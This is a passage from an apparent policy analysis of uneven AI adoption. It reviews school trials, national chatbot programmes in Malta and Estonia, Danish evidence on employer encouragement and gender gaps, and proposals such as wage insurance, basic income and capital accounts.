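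The Malawi experiments also suggest choosing teachers who do the same job as their colleagues, and rewarding them for teaching. Rewards are harder to design for AI because an employer can count how often people use a tool but cannot easily judge what they gain from it. *When Less Is More* (2026) found substantial gaming of usage targets at a firm. AI use is also easier to hide than pits dug in a field, and a respected colleague who uses AI in private cannot set an example. *Barriers to AI Adoption* studied 450 freelancers who sorted images with the help of AI recommendations, and found that concern about what others thought of them affected how much they relied on AI when others could see it.

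Chosen people matter less in the AI market than in villages, because an AI company can reach millions of users directly and a chatbot can answer questions about its own use. In a large randomised trial, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) found that researchers who received AI feedback on their work used language models about 5% more over the next year. The effect was largest among those outside the networks where scientists usually exchange comments. Seeding would probably reach these researchers last, so giving them direct experience of a tool may work better.

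AI tools also change much faster than pit planting, which a farmer can learn once and use for decades. The first users' knowledge of an agent may be out of date before it has passed through three or four colleagues. An organisation would therefore have to retrain those first users with each important release.

None of these experiments varied how close villagers were to the people who developed a technology. In Malawi, specialists trained extension agents, who trained two farmers per village, and the other farmers depended on neighbours to learn. A community may therefore need only a few links to experts, if the people with those links are well placed and willing to teach.

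## Policies to widen AI use and share its gains

A policy to widen AI use will work only if it removes whatever keeps people from using AI. A free subscription helps somebody who cannot afford one, but not a clerk whose employer blocks the website or a nurse whose clinic has no reliable electricity. Different explanations for uneven adoption therefore imply different policies, and the evidence is much better for some of these policies than for others.

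| Problem | Policy | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools cost too much | Free or subsidised access | A randomised trial in Tennessee schools |
| Employers forbid AI or ignore it | Encouragement and training at work | Surveys of Danish workers |
| Nobody nearby can show people how to use it | Advisers, colleges and peer trainers | Trials with farmers and teachers, but few with AI |
| Power, connections or language support are missing | Infrastructure and better models for small languages | Comparisons between countries |
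| Use spreads but profits do not | Taxes, transfers and wider ownership | Proposals only |

### A free tutor that students seldom used

A trial in Tennessee tested free access under unusually favourable conditions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools over two school years and randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each. Students in the chosen grades who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. They practised during the daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes that their schools already held. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

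These students had free software, time set aside to use it and a teacher in the room. They practised for about 30 minutes a week on average but made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Of the 563 students with message records from the second year, 96% tried it at least once. The median student sent it a message on a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others asked for jokes or an essay.

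Test scores rose anyway, by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year and 0.08 in the second year. For a student who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises this last and most favourable figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But the AI tutor may have contributed nothing to these gains. Students received the exercises and the tutor together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The trial implies a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice, which is between the 0.0047 that Eames and colleagues had earlier estimated for Khan Academy without the tutor and the 0.0086 they estimated for the classrooms that used it most efficiently.

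In January 2026 Khan Academy changed the page so that its AI tutor, Khanmigo, opened automatically, but the share of sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way". In a different study's AI tutoring programme, students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, according to LA School Report.

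The trial studied children in compulsory remedial lessons, who are not typical of people who might use AI. Its results are most relevant to tools that an institution gives to everyone, such as a licence for a whole school or company, and less relevant to free chatbots that adults choose to sign up for.

Cheap access can be worth buying even if people use it little. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If tutoring costs $3,000, the programme's average gain of roughly 0.07 standard deviations was more than 40 times as large per dollar. Most of that gain probably came from the exercises and the protected time, so a government could not expect the same return from buying chatbots alone.

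Using AI more can also harm the user, as parents were warned in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later exams, while students whose version gave only tutoring-style guidance did not. Schools therefore face a trade-off, since the kind of chatbot students prefer may be worse for their learning.

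### National programmes in Malta and Estonia

Malta has offered almost its whole population free access to a paid chatbot. The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) announced a two-hour online course in May, open to all residents aged 14 and over. People who finish it receive a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot. The offer includes Maltese citizens abroad, according to Italpress' *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus to all adults after AI course*. OpenAI (2026) describes its agreement with Malta as the first of its kind in the world.

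ChatGPT Plus normally costs €23 a month, according to heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*. At that price, 100,000 subscriptions would cost €27.6 million a year, though a government buying for a whole country presumably pays much less. ChatGPT also has a free version, so Malta's scheme mainly gives people a better version and lets them use it more.

A subsidy like this can waste money. People will take a free subscription if it is worth anything to them, but the country gains only if it is worth more to them than it costs to supply. If a pensioner values it at €5 a month and her use costs €8, the country loses €3 a month. The best argument for the subsidy is that people cannot know what the product is worth to them until they have tried it. A free year lets them find out, and the course may make it worth more by teaching them what to use it for.

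Malta could learn how much people value the subscriptions by seeing who renews when the free year ends. Those who then pay €23 a month themselves presumably find the subscription worth at least that much. If hardly anybody renews, most people either gained little or were content with the free version. OpenAI and Microsoft will benefit from renewals whether or not users do. The government could have produced better evidence by drawing lots to decide who received a subscription in May and who in November, so that researchers could compare the two groups in between. There is no known evaluation of the scheme so far.

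Estonia introduced AI through schools and put more effort into support. Its programme, AI Leap, began in 2025 with 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and their 4,700 teachers. The programme offers teacher training, a learning community in each school and a website where teachers can share materials, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*. Eurydice's *AI Leap Initiative* reports that the programme's backers include the education ministry and the founders of Skype and Wise.

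Apolitical's *AI Leap* puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, half from the ministry and half from companies and other private partners. That is €200 per student. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the programme's app had reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. But the education minister said in May 2026 that only about half of the students were using it (Fintech Baltic, 2026), so the cost per student who used it was closer to €400. Counting schools makes use look more even than it is, as counting firms did with the early internet in the United States.

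The Estonian app, like Khanmigo, responds with questions instead of answers. According to The Innovator, students disliked this at first because they were used to quick answers from ordinary ChatGPT. They can still use ordinary ChatGPT at home, so the minister's figure does not show how much AI they use or whether the school version has replaced the ordinary one.

| Programme | Cost | Reach | Evaluation |
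|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, AI for Everyone | €276 per person a year at retail prices | All residents aged 14 and over may apply | None known |
| Estonia, AI Leap | €4 million in the pilot year | About half of 20,000 students by May 2026 | University of Tartu with Stanford, no known results yet |
| Tennessee, Khan Academy with Khanmigo | About $15 per student a year | Randomly chosen grades in 18 schools | Randomised trial, with small gains and little use of the tutor |

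Estonia planned its evaluation from the beginning, which Malta seems not to have done. Estonia gave every school access at once, so that no student's chances would depend on which school she attended. This was fair, but it left the researchers with no similar schools still waiting for access to serve as a comparison. They can follow how students use the app and how their work changes, but it will be hard to tell what those students would have learned without the app.

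### What employers can change

Most adults who could use AI for something valuable would use it at work, where an employer can forbid, tolerate or promote it. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danes in 11 occupations, such as accounting, law and teaching, in late 2023. Many thought ChatGPT could halve the time some of their tasks took but did not intend to use it for them. When asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use.

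The researchers also told a randomly chosen group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. The group's beliefs changed and were still different two weeks later, but its members had used ChatGPT no more than other participants. Although two weeks is a short time to change how one works, the result suggests that an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI would achieve little. Similarly, hearing about hybrid corn was not enough to get Iowa's farmers to plant it.

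Employers changed quickly without a law requiring it. By late 2024, only 6% of workers in these occupations said their employer prohibited chatbots, while 43% said their employer encouraged their use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of this research, reports how use varied with what the employer did. The figures come from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and compare similar people in the same occupation.

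| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Bought a company chatbot | 57% |
| Offered training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Employer encouragement, which costs almost nothing, was more strongly associated with AI use than a company chatbot was. It was also associated with more frequent use. The share of workers who used AI daily was 7% where employers did nothing, 18% where they only encouraged use and 28% where they did all three.

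Humlum and Vestergaard call these comparisons descriptive, because employers did not choose their policies at random. A firm may encourage AI because it suits the work or because its staff are already enthusiastic. But the estimates barely changed when the researchers controlled for each worker's tasks and for the firm's age, size and productivity. These factors and the firm's ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, which means many similar firms had made different choices. To check whether AI users were simply more likely to notice a policy, the researchers also measured encouragement from colleagues' answers instead of the worker's own, and the association with use became about twice as strong.

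*The uneven transition* (2026), a survey of 1,000 working Danes by Ipsos and the organisation Connected Women in AI, found an even larger difference. About two-thirds of those whose manager actively encouraged AI used it daily, compared with 4% of those who received no encouragement. But the survey compares people across all kinds of jobs. A manager at a marketing agency is more likely to promote AI than one at a slaughterhouse, and the agency's staff would use it more in any case. The gap between 7% and 18% in the earlier study is probably closer to the effect of encouragement, though AI has also become more useful since then.

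Training appears to matter most for closing the gap between men and women. In the May 2025 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used a chatbot at work if their employer did not encourage it. The gap was 5 points where employers encouraged use and 3.6 where they provided training. Encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use, while training narrowed the gap at every level of use. This fits the reasons workers gave in 2023. Of the women who saw large potential time savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 45% said they needed training, whereas men more often mentioned restrictions and confidential data.

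Women's lag behind men in using ChatGPT shrank from 15.9 to 12.3 percentage points between late 2023 and late 2024, a pace at which it would halve in under three years. But most employers' initiatives began in that same year, and Humlum and Vestergaard think they may explain much of the change, so such gaps may not close as quickly unaided.

Ipsos also argues that the gender gap will not close on its own, but its evidence is mixed. Among Danes aged 18 to 30, 63% of women and 64% of men were at least somewhat comfortable using AI at work, compared with 37% and 53% of those aged 49 to 66. If today's young women keep their confidence, the gap will disappear as older workers retire, which may take decades, but if women lose ground during their careers, it will return in each generation. A single survey cannot show which will happen. Among the young, 63% of men had obtained AI tools for themselves,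 compared with 46% of women, so an employer that leaves staff to find their own tools will probably end up with more men using them.

Governments have limited power over what managers say to their staff, but they can subsidise training and are large employers themselves. Danish private firms were about 4 percentage points more likely than public employers to encourage staff to use chatbots, after allowing for occupation and other differences. A ministry could narrow that gap by writing clear rules for its own offices, which would cost less than a national licence.

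### Whether workers gain from using AI sooner

The case for encouraging workers to adopt AI quickly depends on how they benefit, and in Denmark they had not gained higher pay from it. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records through December 2024 and compared chatbot users with similar non-users. Users already earned more before ChatGPT's release, but their earnings and hours had not changed relative to non-users' since then. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used a chatbot every day and for those whose employer encouraged use, offered training and provided a company chatbot.

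On average, users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and 85% of those who saved time spent some of it on other tasks. Any benefit therefore probably went to employers and their customers, or to the workers as easier work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with students' use of it.

Up to the end of 2024, a typical Danish worker who put off using chatbots does not seem to have lost income as a result. This finding may not apply to agents that can do a day's work unsupervised, which hardly anyone in the survey could have used. There was one sign of longer-term gains: adopters were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people who move to better jobs usually earn more, so chatbots may not have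 been the cause.

Humlum and Vestergaard point out that policies to widen AI use tend to bring in people who have less to gain, because those who gain most adopt it without help. Multiplying the average gain of current users by the number of people a policy is meant to add would therefore probably overstate its benefit.

### Advisers, colleges and colleagues

Small firms have no training department, and a plumber with a free AI licence would still have to work out which part of his paperwork to give to an AI agent. Agricultural extension is one model for helping them. It sent advisers to farms and probably helped reduce the advantage of farms near the experiment stations. Similarly, an adviser on AI could visit a firm, look at how it writes quotes or chases unpaid bills, set up one useful application, and return a month later to check whether anyone is using it. These advisers could be based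 at colleges, since students are already among the heaviest users of AI and local firms could take them on for short projects.

An Ipsos survey of Danish workers gives this idea some support. Asked what would most help them use AI, 28% said more time to learn and experiment, 23% concrete examples for their role, 16% better access to tools and 12% colleagues to learn alongside. An adviser or colleague could provide examples, but only an employer can give workers more time. Women aged 49 to 66 were more likely than younger women to want examples, and 36% of them said the main obstacle was that AI did not seem relevant to their tasks. Some of them may be right, and a good adviser would tell them so, which a salesman has less reason to do.

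There is no known trial of an AI extension service for small firms or of colleges as local hubs. Estonia's learning communities are the nearest equivalent among the programmes described here. The closest experimental evidence comes from educational software. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged children to use a reading program. The children used it more but did not read better. In another study, training and supporting teachers to organise practice with mathematics software raised both use and test scores. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, report an experiment in India that gave schools similar help with Khan Academy. Advisers may therefore do more good by changing how people organise their work than by urging them to use AI.

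Whether an adviser is worth the money depends mainly on how many firms would have adopted AI anyway. Suppose that advice causes an extra share a of firms to adopt. If each firm has n employees paid w a year, and AI saves a share s of their time, then

yearly benefit per firm advised = a × n × w × s

Suppose an adviser costs $100,000 a year and helps 100 firms, or $1,000 per firm. If a firm has five employees paid $50,000 each and AI saves 3% of their time, as in the Danish survey, adoption is worth $7,500 a year, provided the firm uses that time well. The advice then pays for itself in the first year if it causes more than 13% of firms to adopt. This threshold depends on the kind of work. Danish marketing staff reported savings of 6.1%, which would lower the threshold to 7%, while teachers reported 0.7%, which would raise it to 57%. A service with few advisers should start with the kinds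 of firm that save the most time.

The service could measure the effect of its visits by offering them to firms in random order and comparing firms offered visits early with those still waiting. It could also test whom to train. In a town of small firms, following the results from Malawi might mean training two local bookkeepers who know the same people, instead of bringing in one engineer from an AI company.

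### Barriers that contacts cannot remove

In poorer countries, friends and advisers often cannot remove the obstacles to using AI. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a report by Kapur and Rosenberg for the think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies. It argues that the gap between what AI can do and what it does in practice is a more consequential problem than the latest models' capabilities. The report notes that organisations in the Global South must deploy AI with few resources, limited government capacity and fragile institutions. A health ministry official might have a cousin at OpenAI and still lack the staff to maintain a patient database for an AI system to read.

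Kapur and Rosenberg want to learn how AI can fit into existing workflows and social structures, so they allow that relationships affect how a tool spreads once it works. But seeding cannot fix poor access in a village that shares one phone with an intermittent signal.

Language is another barrier. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that countries whose main languages have little digital text use AI significantly less, even after controlling for income. Governments can offer courses in local languages, as Malta did in Maltese and English, but they cannot easily make American models fluent in those languages. Governments and universities can collect the text and recordings needed for training, but developers must be willing to use them.

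The objection that gaps in AI use close without intervention is weakest for the gap between rich and poor countries. American states have been converging in their use of Claude, but rich and poor countries have not been converging in their use of AI. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* quotes Microsoft's estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used AI in the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%.

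Gaps normally widen early in an S-curve, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that the South's delay is growing. A better measure is the difference between the two groups' values of ln(x / (1 − x)), as in the comparison of rural and metropolitan counties. This difference would have stayed constant if the South were adopting later but at the same pace, but it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The South therefore seems to be adopting slightly more slowly as well as later, although the change is small and the estimates are rough.

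The World Bank warns that countries that lag in AI could suffer "premature de-professionalization", the loss of the chance to create high-skilled, well-paid jobs. It also says that the long-term gains from AI depend on infrastructure, skills and changes in how organisations work. These investments complement each other, so a poor country that bought chatbot licences before investing in electricity would probably gain little from the licences.

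### Taxes, transfers and wider ownership

Even if training and free tools led everyone to use AI, most of the profits could still go to a few companies and their shareholders. A larger share of people use AI in Norway and the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, but that gives them no claim on the profits of American developers.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a sequence of measures for the United States. The government would first collect better data on jobs lost to AI. It could then try to slow job losses with wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that keep their staff, and training grants. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government would give a large part of the workforce long-term income support. Amodei suggests a universal basic income, financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains,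 and also mentions universal capital accounts. His own company would presumably pay some of these taxes. But he gives no tax rates, and the expensive measures would begin only after much of the harm had occurred.

The milder proposals have familiar weaknesses. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when somebody has to take a lower-paid job. If the scheme covered half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year, but someone who found no job would receive nothing. Tax incentives for keeping staff mostly pay firms to keep people they would have kept anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 employees plans to dismiss five, and a credit of $2,000 for each remaining employee persuades it to dismiss only three. The government pays the credit for 97 people to save two jobs, or $97,000 per job saved. Amodei accepts that such policies are inefficient and expects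 growth from AI to cover the cost.

A basic income needs much more money. Paying every American adult $1,000 a year would cost about $270 billion. A 25% tax on the extra profits from AI would raise that much only if those profits exceeded $1 trillion a year. The sum looks impossible if AI adds little to the economy and modest if it produces the very fast growth that Amodei expects.

Forecasts differ widely on that premise. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. If Acemoglu were right, there would be few displaced workers to support and little new income to tax. But his forecast and the Danish finding of no effect on pay both predate the wide use of coding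 agents. A tax that rises automatically with AI companies' profits would suit this uncertainty, because it would raise little if the profits never came.

Capital accounts would give people a share of the profits as owners. The government would put money into an account for each citizen and invest it, perhaps in a broad fund of company shares. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect, so if the government buys after everyone has recognised how valuable AI companies will be, citizens will earn only an ordinary return. An account of $5,000 that earns 5% pays $250 a year, which could not replace a wage. To give people a larger part of the gains, the government would have to buy early, make much larger deposits or require companies to hand over shares.

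All of these measures work best in the country where the companies pay their taxes. Amodei writes mainly about the United States, though he thinks most of his recommendations are relevant elsewhere. Malta can teach its citizens to use ChatGPT, but it cannot tax most of OpenAI's profits or the capital gains of Californian shareholders. It could tax the company's sales in Malta, but OpenAI might raise its prices there in response, which would discourage the use that the government paid to promote.
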